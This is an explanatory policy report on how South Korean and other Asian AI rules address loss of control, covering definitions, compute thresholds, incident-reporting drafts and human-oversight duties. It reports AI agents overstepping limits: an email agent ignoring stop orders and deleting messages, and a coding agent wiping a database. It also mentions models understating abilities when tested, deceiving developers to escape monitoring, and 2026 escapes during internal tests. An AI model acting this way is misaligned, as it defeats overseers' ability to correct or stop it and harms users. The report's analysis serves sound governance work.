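# How East and Southeast Asian AI rules handle the risk of losing control of AI

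## What does loss of control mean, and what can a law require about it?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence means that an AI system acts outside its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For decades, the idea was discussed mainly by writers on superintelligent machines. It entered law and official guidance in the 2020s, as companies began to sell AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, browsers or payment systems. In East and Southeast Asia, South Korea and Japan have passed general AI statutes, China has issued binding rules on generative AI alongside a series of safety frameworks, and Singapore relies on published guidance. None of these is mainly about loss of control, and how far each one covers it depends a good deal on its wording.

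A small case from February 2026 illustrates loss of control. Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems behave as people intend, had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to replace older parts of its conversation record with a shorter summary, which left out her instruction to wait. The agent then began deleting emails. Yue sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the first asking what was going on and the last ordering it to stop, but it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. This is Yue's own account, which Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced on his weblog.

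Accounts of the damage differ. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempted deletion. Yue's phrase, "speedrun deleting your inbox", fits the OECD version better.

Whether Yue lost control depends on the definition. In its survey of the term, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that definition means Yue lost control for several minutes. The International AI Safety Report, a large expert review of the science, sets a much higher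 bar. Its 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, whose wording *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Yue's case doesn't meet that definition, because she only had to run to another computer.

The higher bar has support in Asia. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Its contributors include staff of the Korean and Japanese AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI and advise government, and of Chinese companies and laboratories, all writing in a personal capacity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a lower bar, requiring only that developers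 can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. One policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", which seems fair.

### Degrees of loss, and a dispute about the word

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to clarify the term by sorting outcomes instead of definitions. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to assess. They then sorted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), which produced three degrees of loss of control.

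Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure that Stix and colleagues took from a 2011 American assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. Their examples are a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. Yue's inbox is also a case of deviation. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt, and recovery takes a long time even after people pull the machines offline. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this category. The other four end in human extinction and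 are classed as strict loss of control, which covers total and permanent harm.

Stix and colleagues would use the term "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict degrees. They give two reasons: none of their 12 scenarios falls below the $1.4 billion line, and the EU Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the European market. The second reason is stronger, because they took their scenarios from works on the implications of future AI progress, which were unlikely to include everyday mishaps. Their chart also holds less information than its two axes suggest, because they used one estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence. It has no place for a program that does little damage but that nobody can stop, and a regulator would very much want to know about one.

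Deviations matter for the study of law, whatever one calls them, because they are the cases that reach authorities, and Stix and colleagues accept that some may be early signs of something worse. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, argues that each degree calls for different legal obligations, since a regulator who treats them alike will overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for grave ones. It is therefore simplest to define loss of control by whether people can correct or stop the system, and to state the size of the damage separately.

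*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, July 2026) raises the more basic objection that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control, leaving it unclear what has been lost. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This requires a person or group able to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to cope with obstacles; and parts whose own goals do not conflict with those of the whole. These requirements help diagnose failures. Yue had a clear goal, and her sensing worked, since she watched the commands go by on her phone, but intervention failed.

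The complaint is strongest against phrases like "outside of anyone's control", which define control by repeating the word, and weaker against the EU Code, which at least lists three abilities that people might lose. But the proposed replacement is very broad. Under it, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance when fabricated evidence overwhelms the courts, and the examples include cases as minor as an airline chatbot granting discounts against company policy. Chin and colleagues also leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to context. A legislature that put their definition into a statute would struggle to say what it excluded. In practice, rules cover narrower matters that an inspector can check.

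### Autonomy, controllability and shutdown

One such matter is autonomy, the degree to which a system plans and acts without a person approving each step. A rule can limit it before anything goes wrong. Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's affordances, the resources and opportunities it has to act on the world, from its permissions, its authorisation to use them, and recommend limiting both to what the task needs. An agent that can read mail and draft a list, but has no access to the delete function, cannot empty an inbox even if it loses the user's instructions. Yue's restriction was only a sentence in a conversation, so it stopped working when the agent lost that sentence. Tighter limits make an agent less useful and lead to more requests for approval. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that two developers, Perplexity and Anthropic, identify approval fatigue as a core weakness,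 because users who see enough confirmation prompts begin to approve them without looking.

Controllability is the ability of people to direct, correct, limit and stop a system, though the Chinese term (可控) also covers political control, cybersecurity and domestic technology. Laws usually pursue it through human oversight, the arrangements that let a person monitor a system, step in and override it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a common point of comparison, requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system with a stop button and to "disregard, override or reverse the output". The Singapore AI Safety Institute goes further and lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for agents. Interruptibility means that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Oversight means that people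 make decisions at defined points. A company can have either without the other. Yue was watching closely but had no way to stop the system within reach, and an operator with an excellent stop mechanism is no better off if nobody is watching.

Shutdown means stopping a running system, or withdrawing a model or service, whether the operator decides to do so or an authority orders it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises developers to build the shutdown mechanism as a privilege of the surrounding system, outside the agent's own reasoning. As the inbox case shows, a message ordering an agent to stop is only more text for it to process, whereas ending the program on the host computer does not depend on the agent's response. Even a successful shutdown does not restore the deleted emails, so a rule about shutdown may need a companion rule about undoing what the system has done. An authority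 can make a company withdraw a service that runs on the company's servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and change the model's trained parameters.

### What can set off a duty

Every duty needs a trigger, the fact or evidence that makes it apply. AI rules use six main kinds of trigger, which become available at very different times.

Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is known before the model is released and so before it can harm the public. South Korea and California both use it as a threshold. California's 2025 statute, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the catastrophic risks the law addresses include a model evading the control of its developer or user. However, compute measures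 scale and doesn't show how a system behaves. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The Institute for Law & AI still defends thresholds, arguing that governments set speed limits even though the choice of 65 miles per hour over 66 is also arbitrary.

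Test results can come before release or at any time after it, so they can precede harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes pre-release tests as early indicators but warns that readers may mistake them for assurances of safety. The reliability of the results depends heavily on how long the testers had, how much access they got and who paid them. Loss of control also poses a particular problem for testing, because a model that can tell it is being tested may understate what it can do. A duty triggered by test results may therefore miss the systems that most need it.

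A system's field of use, such as medicine or the power grid, is determined when someone decides to use it there, which is normally before any harm occurs. A rule based on field of use covers a system with modest capabilities in a dangerous setting, but tends to miss a powerful general-purpose agent used for ordinary office work.

The number of users becomes known only after a service is released, and may pass a threshold before or after the first harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that companies that host models could publish download and query counts, because developers disclose so little about what happens to their models after release. Developers averaged 15% on that part of a 2024 transparency index. A count of users does not help with internal use, where a developer runs a model inside its own organisation, and the AI escapes of 2026 began in developers' own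 tests.

A duty triggered by an incident applies only after something has gone wrong, though a rule that covers near misses can still take effect before serious harm occurs. The drafter has to specify which events are reportable, and that depends on how loss of control is defined. Taken literally, the EU Code's wording would make the deleted inbox reportable, while under the International AI Safety Report's wording no report would be due until recovery was already extremely costly or impossible. Barrett and colleagues also record the view that losing control is itself a harm, which would make a report due even if nothing was damaged.

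Finally, an official finding can come before or after harm, but an authority must first learn of the matter and examine it.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) sets out a scale of warning levels. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research settings. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point the same way, and level 3 means a consistent pattern across deployments. At level 4 there is measurable harm. At level 5 the means of control are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures do not work. A law that required proof of measurable harm would therefore not apply until level 4. Legislators can avoid this delay by combining triggers, as California did. Its law uses compute to determine which developers it covers, and requires them to report when a critical safety incident occurs, a category that includes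 loss of control.

### Which texts bind

The legal force of a sentence about human control depends on the kind of document it appears in. A statute is passed by the legislature and can create duties and penalties. A decree is issued by the president or cabinet under powers granted by a statute, and usually supplies the figures and procedures. A ministerial notice adds technical detail, and is binding only as far as the statute or decree has delegated the power. A technical standard sets out how to build, test or run a system, and is generally voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. Voluntary guidance contains only recommendations. Lawyers call binding rules hard law. Soft law is official guidance or standards that carry no penalty of their own, though a customer may write them into a contract, or a court may consider them when deciding whether a company took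 reasonable care.

A document's title and the verbs used to describe it don't reliably show whether it is binding. The Singapore AI Safety Institute uses the word "mandates" both for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is law, and for the circuit breakers and "one-click control" in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is guidance. China's "interim measures" are fully binding, although the name sounds provisional.

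The four main regimes stand as follows.

- South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It is a statute and binds AI businesses.
- China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and bind companies that offer such services to the public. The AI Safety Governance Framework, whose version 2.0 dates from September 2025, binds nobody.
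- Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the whole of it has been in force since 1 September 2025. It is a statute, but it carries no penalties for companies.
- Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary.

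## What must developers of the largest models do under South Korea's AI Basic Act?

Like California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act determines which companies owe safety duties partly by how much computation was used to train their models. The Korean duties are in Article 32, whose title the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) translates as "Obligation to ensure artificial intelligence safety". Lawyers and officials usually call the systems it covers high-performance AI. High-impact AI is a separate category with its own articles, and it depends on the field of use, such as health care or lending. A system can belong to both categories.

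Officials described the duties as a world first when the Act took effect in January 2026, as Jie reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). That description is fair if only countries are counted, but California's SB 53 had come into force three weeks earlier, and the EU's duties for the largest general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

### What Article 32 requires

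The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, is a critic of the rules for carrying out the article. It summarises the article's requirements in comments it sent to the science ministry on 24 August 2026. According to BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), an operator must identify, assess and reduce risks across the AI's whole life cycle, build a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. A ZDNet Korea report by Kim Dong-won (2026), *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, lists the same requirements and applies the risk work to both development and operation.

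The duty covers the model's whole life cycle, so one round of tests before release does not meet it. A model's risks change when its developer gives it new tools or when customers connect it to their own systems, so the developer has to keep checking for new ones. The monitoring duty also implies that the developer needs some way to find out what the model does once other people are running it.

Article 32 does not prescribe a particular test or set a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back, and a release does not need the minister's approval. A developer could find a real chance of losing control of its model, reduce that chance somewhat, report the result and release the model. The minister would then have to rely on the general powers described in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* to inspect operators and order suspensions or corrections.

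### Who has to comply

The duties fall on "AI business operators". Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a practising lawyer, explains in the column *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that the term covers companies that develop and provide AI, as well as companies that build products or services on AI provided by others. A firm does not become an operator merely because its staff summarise internal documents with a chatbot.

Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the Act applies outside Korea's borders, so it can cover foreign developers. DLA Piper adds that operators with no address or place of business in the country must appoint a domestic agent. Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the Act excludes national defence and security, and that the government plans separate legislation for them.

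The Act is much less clear about AI that a company uses only internally. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, raised this problem at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, which Kim Dong-won (2026) covered in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Kang gave the example of a bank that screens loan applicants with a model it built itself. The bank could argue that it provides loans to its customers but provides no AI to anyone, and so is not an operator. Kang said that the wording leaves room for this reading and that legislators should close the gap, but did not claim that the reading is correct.

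Business groups worry about the opposite reading. The Federation of Korean Industries has asked for 19 changes to the Act. Park Dong-hae (2026) reports in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* that one of its complaints is that AI used only internally is regulated like services for outside customers. Both sides want the text changed, but they disagree about what it currently means.

Kang was talking about lending, but the uncertainty may be even greater for frontier models. A developer can run a new model internally for months, giving it access to code and computers, before any customer sees it. If a company becomes an operator only by providing AI, a developer with no product on the Korean market might have no duties under Article 32 during that period. The words "life cycle" suggest that a developer already selling AI in Korea must deal with risks from the development stage too, but neither reading is settled.

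### The decree's conditions

Article 32 leaves it to a presidential decree to specify which AI carries the duties. The decree sets three conditions:

- the cumulative computation used for training is at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- the AI applies state-of-the-art technology;
- it may have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety and basic rights.

All of the conditions must hold at once. Kim Dong-won and BSA both say so explicitly, and DLA Piper joins the conditions with "and". Shorter accounts, including Cooley's, cause confusion by defining high-performance AI by the compute figure alone. BSA itself does the same later in its submission, where it treats any AI above the figure as covered.

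The compute condition is a numerical threshold, but the technology and risk conditions require judgement. "State-of-the-art" is a moving standard, so a model that meets it in 2026 may no longer meet it in 2028, even though thousands of companies still run it. The risk condition is slightly circular, because a developer has to assess how much harm its system might do to find out whether it has a duty to make that assessment. A company that wants to avoid Article 32 therefore has an incentive to judge its model's risks leniently in the initial assessment.

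#### A total, not a speed

The threshold counts the total operations used to train a model, however long the training took. Many descriptions mistake it for a measure of speed. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, for instance, defines high-performance AI as a system with a computational capability of 10^26 floating-point operations *per second*. The two measures are easy to confuse because FLOPs, with a small s, is a count of operations, while FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.

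The threshold is a total of 10^26 operations, which a large company can reach. A cluster that sustains 10^19 operations per second gets there in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If the threshold were 10^26 operations per second, the law would apply to nothing, because meeting it would require a machine 100 million times as fast as an exascale supercomputer, which performs 10^18 operations per second.

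#### Working out whether a model is above the line

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute with a standard approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations each parameter takes part in per token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four more occur when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameter. Only *active* parameters count, because many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token.

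Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations, which is a fifth above the threshold. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 28 trillion tokens takes 6 × 4 × 10^10 × 2.8 × 10^13, or about 6.7 × 10^24, operations. That is about a fifteenth of the threshold, even though the second model processed more text, because each token required 25 times less compute. The second model could have many hundreds of billions of parameters in total and the result would be the same, because the calculation uses only active parameters.

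The approximation covers only the main training run. Under the draft rules that BSA quotes, the total includes "all training-related computation", including data preprocessing and fine-tuning. An operator may leave out computation that did not materially contribute to the model's performance. So a model that the formula puts at 9 × 10^25 might be above or below the threshold, depending on how much computation its developer used after the main run and how much the developer excludes.

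It is unclear which models the ministry regards as covered. Officials tied the duty to "frontier" AI in January, but the Act does not name any models, and developers seldom publish the parameter and token counts of their leading systems. BSA has put effort into the details, which suggests that some of its members expect the duties to apply to them now or soon.

### The notice on how to comply

Paragraph 3 of Article 32 leaves the methods of compliance to a ministerial notice, and the ministry has produced at least two drafts. It published one for comment in September 2025 as part of a larger package. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, that draft would have required an operator to report within three months of confirmation that its system was covered, and every year after that. It would also have had to report within one month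 of a material change or a newly discovered risk, and within seven days of a serious incident.

The 2026 draft is much stricter about incidents. The operator would have to tell the ministry within 24 hours of becoming aware of one. It would then have to report on its first response within seven days of that notification, and on the outcome within fifteen. The outcome report would have to cover the cause, the scale of the damage, the steps taken (including removal of any remaining risk) and a plan to prevent a repeat. The table compares both drafts with the foreign laws that BSA and Kim Dong-won discuss.

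| Rule | Ordinary deadline for an incident report | Shorter deadline for grave cases |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2025 draft notice | 7 days, for serious incidents | None |
| South Korea, 2026 draft notice | 24 hours, with follow-up reports 7 and 15 days later | None |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | None |
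| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a possible death; 2 days for widespread infringement or grave disruption of critical infrastructure |

#### What would count as an incident

The 2026 draft defines risk as the possibility that AI will infringe on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights at any point in its life cycle, combined with the severity of the potential damage. An "AI-related safety incident" occurs when an AI failure or similar event causes such an infringement or seriously harms public safety.

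None of the clauses that BSA quotes mentions autonomy, loss of control, tests of a model's capabilities or stopping a model. The closest is the requirement to remove remaining risk after an incident. That might mean withdrawing the model, but the operator chooses how to meet the requirement. The Act does mention autonomy in its definition of an AI system. In the translation published as CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an AI system is one that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions "with various levels of autonomy and adaptability". This definition covers every level of autonomy, so it triggers no extra duty for an agent that acts on its own.

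California's law, which BSA summarises in a footnote, is more specific. Its critical safety incidents include loss of control over a model, if this causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to escape control or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

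The Korean draft could still cover many cases of loss of control, because basic rights are so broad. BSA notes that the Korean constitution protects rights including privacy, property, equality, free expression and the choice of occupation. If an agent broke into a stranger's server and its developer could not get it out, the owner's property and privacy would be at stake, and the developer would probably have to report it even if nobody was injured. But if a model switched off the monitoring inside its developer's own laboratory and did no damage, the developer would probably not have to report it in Korea. The second case is the more useful warning, because it comes before anyone outside the laboratory is harmed.

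#### The industry's objections

BSA agrees that the bar for reporting should be high, but argues that the draft's wording fails to set one. A literal reading might cover an inaccurate answer that infringed somebody's rights in a small way. Companies would then send in trivial reports, and officials would have to search through them for the dangerous cases. BSA also warns that if every risk that materialises counts as an incident, companies have an incentive to identify fewer risks so that they have less to report. This is a good objection, because the whole of Article 32 starts from the developer's own list of risks.

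BSA wants the ministry to define incidents by concrete and severe harm, such as death, serious injury or major property damage, and cites California's law as a model. This definition would exclude most early signs of loss of control. It is also narrower than California's law, which has a category for deceptive models that doesn't require such harm.

The draft counts reporting deadlines from when the operator becomes aware of an incident. BSA also asks whether awareness means first suspicion, reasonable belief or confirmation, and would prefer confirmation. Waiting for confirmation would do little harm for most software faults, but when an operator cannot stop its system, outside help may be most useful in the hours between suspicion and confirmation. The draft already meets part of BSA's concern by splitting the report into stages, so the company need not explain the cause on the first day.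 BSA has a stronger case on the last stage, because fifteen days is a short time to find the cause of a failure in a large model.

Another complaint concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Under the draft, an operator whose "substantial modification" brings an AI within Article 32 takes on all the article's duties, including those about risks from the original training. BSA objects that such an operator knows nothing about the original data or test results, while the developer of the base model has no such duties because its model was below the threshold. The draft does not define "substantial modification."

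Ordinary fine-tuning will probably rarely add enough compute to have this effect. Tuning a model with 1 trillion active parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.006% of the threshold, so the base model would already have to be almost exactly at the threshold. The risk condition is more likely to have this effect. A model might have passed the compute threshold without threatening anyone's life until a customer built it into a system that controls something dangerous. Whether that counts depends on whether Article 32 applies to models or to the systems built on them, and BSA complains that neither the Act nor the draft settles this. It wants the duties to apply to models, since one model may be used in hundreds of different applications.

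#### Delay, and where the notice stands

BSA mainly asked the ministry to wait before issuing a binding notice. In March 2026 the ministry had set up a study group on reforming the Act, with members from universities, industry associations (including BSA) and civil society. BSA expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable test, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and who should bear them. It argues that a binding notice would pre-empt the group's conclusions and lead companies to build reporting procedures that they would soon have to rebuild. That would be a real burden, but BSA objects to much more than the timing of the notice. In December 2025, before the Act took effect, it had urged the government to suspend all of the duties on business in Articles 31 to 36.

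The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, and it is unclear whether the ministry has adopted it since. Until it does, operators' binding duties under Article 32 come from the Act and the decree, and non-binding guidelines fill in the detail. A covered developer already has to manage its risks and submit results to the minister, but it has no binding definition of an incident and no fixed deadline for reporting one.

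Companies may also dispute whether the statute delegates enough power to require incident reporting, which BSA describes as an additional duty that the draft creates. The ministry can reply that prompt reporting is a method of responding to incidents and submitting results, both of which Article 32 requires. That seems the better reading, though a company facing a penalty for a report that was 30 hours late would have reason to challenge it.

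### Is compute a sensible place to draw the line?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, wants South Korea to drop the compute criterion. Its *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) calls compute "not a reliable predictor of risk" and describes training inputs as arbitrary. It recommends that the country's AI safety institute test models after deployment in high-impact sectors, track failures and incidents, and publish its findings, so that oversight is based on how systems perform in practice.

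The criticism of training compute as a measure is correct but incomplete. Training methods improve, so the same ability takes less computation each year, and a company can train a small model on the outputs of a large one for a fraction of the original cost. The measure also doesn't count computation during use, when a model may work on a problem for hours, or reflect the tools and permissions an agent has. An agent built on the 40-billion-parameter model above, with access to a company's payments and servers, could do far more damage than a much larger model that only answers questions.

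Defenders of compute thresholds, such as the Institute for Law & AI, value them because they can be applied before harm occurs, even if compute doesn't predict risk precisely. A developer plans its computing budget before training begins, so it can know months ahead that it will cross the threshold and can have its safety procedures ready. A model also can't lower its compute figure by hiding what it can do. Under ITIF's alternative, testing after deployment would come too late for a model that escaped control during development, as happened in the summer of 2026.

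The case for compute is strongest when it serves as a simple first filter, followed by closer examination of the models it selects. South Korea's combination of conditions seems to work this way, and Kim Dong-won reports that the government intends to weigh computation, technical level and the likely extent of harm together. But the technology and risk conditions can only exempt models above the threshold of 10^26 operations, such as a large model that threatens nobody. They can't bring in a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25. They also make coverage less certain, since a developer above the threshold can still dispute whether the rules apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold, and also lets the European Commission designate models below that level.

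### Changes to the Act in 2026

The National Assembly has amended the Act once, on 30 December 2025, without changing the duties in Article 32. Part of the amendment took effect with the original Act on 22 January 2026, and the rest took effect with a revised decree on 21 July. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the amendment reorganises the national AI strategy committee, supports the training of specialists, protects groups who have difficulty using AI, and encourages public bodies to buy AI products.

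*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (Ahn Se-jun, 2026) reviews nine bills that members of the Assembly introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026, some of which would go further than the current Act. A bill from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. If designation did not depend on compute, it could cover models below the 10^26 threshold. Another, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would require operators to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and to manage the security risks and malfunctions that come from connecting it to outside systems. These duties would address the practical causes of loss of control more directly than anything in Article 32. In early August, seven of the nine bills were before the Assembly's science committee and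 two were still open for public notice.

The ministry is also working on its own reform. By September its study group had begun turning its conclusions into draft legal provisions, and the new subjects under review included agents and robots, as Lee Na-yeon reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (2026).

On 6 November the national AI strategy committee adopted principles for all AI legislation, after legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months. Kim Dong-won reports that ministries are to amend existing laws before writing new ones, and to prefer clarifying companies' existing standards to adding duties. New rules can follow quickly where the misuse of AI poses a danger to life, safety or basic rights that has become real and that existing law cannot handle. A compute threshold, by contrast, is meant to apply before a danger becomes real. At the same meeting, the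 committee created a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI action plan.

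## When does South Korean law require that a person can oversee or stop an AI system?

The AI Basic Act requires human oversight only for high-impact AI, and whether a system falls into that category depends on what it is used for, not on its capabilities. A small program that ranks job applicants can qualify, but the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails would not, because the Act does not list inbox management among its fields.

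### How a system becomes high-impact AI

To meet the definition, a system must "have the potential to significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights", in CSET's translation, and be used in a listed field. Six of the ten fields mainly concern physical safety: energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear materials and facilities, and transport. The other four mainly concern rights: the analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests, judgments about individuals such as hiring and loan decisions, decisions by public bodies that affect the public, and the assessment of pupils. The government may add fields by decree, but lawyers still counted ten in August 2026.

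Whether the requirement applies depends on the field in which a company uses the AI, not on the company's industry. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), the lawyer Lee Geun-woo gives the example of a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI, which puts that AI in the hiring field. Because the Act names hiring and loans only as examples, Lee thinks the same field could also include promotions and insurance underwriting.

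Under the ministry's guidelines, a system in a listed field must also have a potentially serious effect to fall within the category. Seriousness depends on how far the harm could reach, how often it could occur, what a malfunction would do and how much a person actually intervenes. Lee contrasts a tool that corrects spelling in CVs with one that scores and ranks the applicants. Both are used in hiring, but only the second in effect decides who is rejected. The 2025 draft guidelines also included a test of how much the AI raises the risk above the existing level (Bae, Kim & Lee, *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines*, 2025). Under that test, an AI controller no more dangerous than the equipment it replaced might fall outside the category even if a failure of either could kill people.

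Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. This does not hold in every field; whether a medical device is high-impact depends on its classification under a separate law. But in many cases the Act requires oversight only of systems that would otherwise have little of it, which gives companies a good reason to keep a person in charge.

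A company that has concluded its system is outside the high-impact category has no duty under Article 34 to keep the human reviewer's role meaningful. Approval fatigue can turn the review into a formality, and the system would then have become high-impact without any change to the software, possibly without anyone noticing. Lee warns that naming an approver will not help a company whose staff just copy the AI's ranking, and that an interface with only an approve button may even serve as evidence against the company.

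The final guidelines of January 2026 define high-impact AI very narrowly. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Sangchul Park, 2026) lists what they cover, including fully automated electricity and water supply, fully automated hiring, health services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene, and ships that navigate themselves. The ministry said that few current uses qualify apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which drive without a person ready to take over, and that the rules are aimed at future risks. But the decree exempts self-driving cars, self-navigating ships, nuclear power facilities and digital medical products from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with the laws of their own sectors. The Act may therefore require little of self-driving cars, the main current example of high-impact AI, though transport law may require a good deal.

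### Asking the ministry to confirm

Article 33 requires an operator to check whether its AI is high-impact before providing it. If the answer is unclear, the operator may ask the science minister to confirm, and the minister may consult a committee of experts. The ministry opened an online desk for these requests when the Act took effect. According to Lee, applicants must first make their own assessment, then submit an outline of the product and its training data. A reply takes considerable time, so companies have to allow for it in their launch schedules. A separate help desk gives free advice but does not decide cases.

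Eichen points out that the ministry's answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court. Lee advises companies to keep a written record even when they conclude that their AI is not high-impact, because without one they cannot prove that they checked.

The criteria may soon change. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”* (September 2026) that the government had begun revising the guidelines on confirmation and on operators' duties to reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport. The government was aiming for January 2027, or the first half of that year at the latest.

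### What operators must do, and who can press the button

Article 34 requires an operator that provides high-impact AI, or a product or service using it, to:

- draw up and run a risk management plan;
- plan how to explain the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and its training data, as far as is technically feasible;
- draw up and run a plan to protect users;
- put people in charge of managing and overseeing the AI;
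- keep documents that prove it has taken these measures.

The national AI strategy committee can add further measures. The article doesn't mention stopping a system, but the official guidelines do. They divide oversight between the developer and the company that provides a service using the AI. Eichen describes the division as follows.

| Task | Developer | Company providing a service with the AI |
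|---|---|---|
| Deciding when people step in | Designs the criteria | Applies them, and keeps the ability to pause, restart or disable the system |
| Means of stepping in | Builds error detection, an emergency stop and diagnostic tools | Gives its staff access to the diagnostic tools and the power to override |
| Inspection | Sets a schedule and names the people responsible | Does the same |
| Training | Teaches the companies that use the system how it works, how it commonly fails and how to respond | Teaches end users what it can and cannot do |

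Under the decree, the second company may adopt the developer's measures for risk management, explanation and user protection if it has not materially modified the system. Eichen notes that this exception does not cover oversight or records. The company's own staff must therefore be able to use a stop button, and showing an inspector that the developer built one is not enough. The company must also keep its records for five years and publish the name and contact details of the person responsible for the system.

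These provisions have less legal force than the table suggests. Article 34 makes human oversight compulsory, but on the details it provides only that the minister "may recommend" that operators comply. An emergency stop is therefore a recommended way to meet a binding duty. An operator that cannot stop its system would struggle to show that people oversee it, but one with a slow or awkward way to stop it could argue that its method was enough. The items that Park and Eichen list do not set how quickly a stop must work or require that the AI be unable to interfere with it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's principle of interruptibility does cover interference by the AI.

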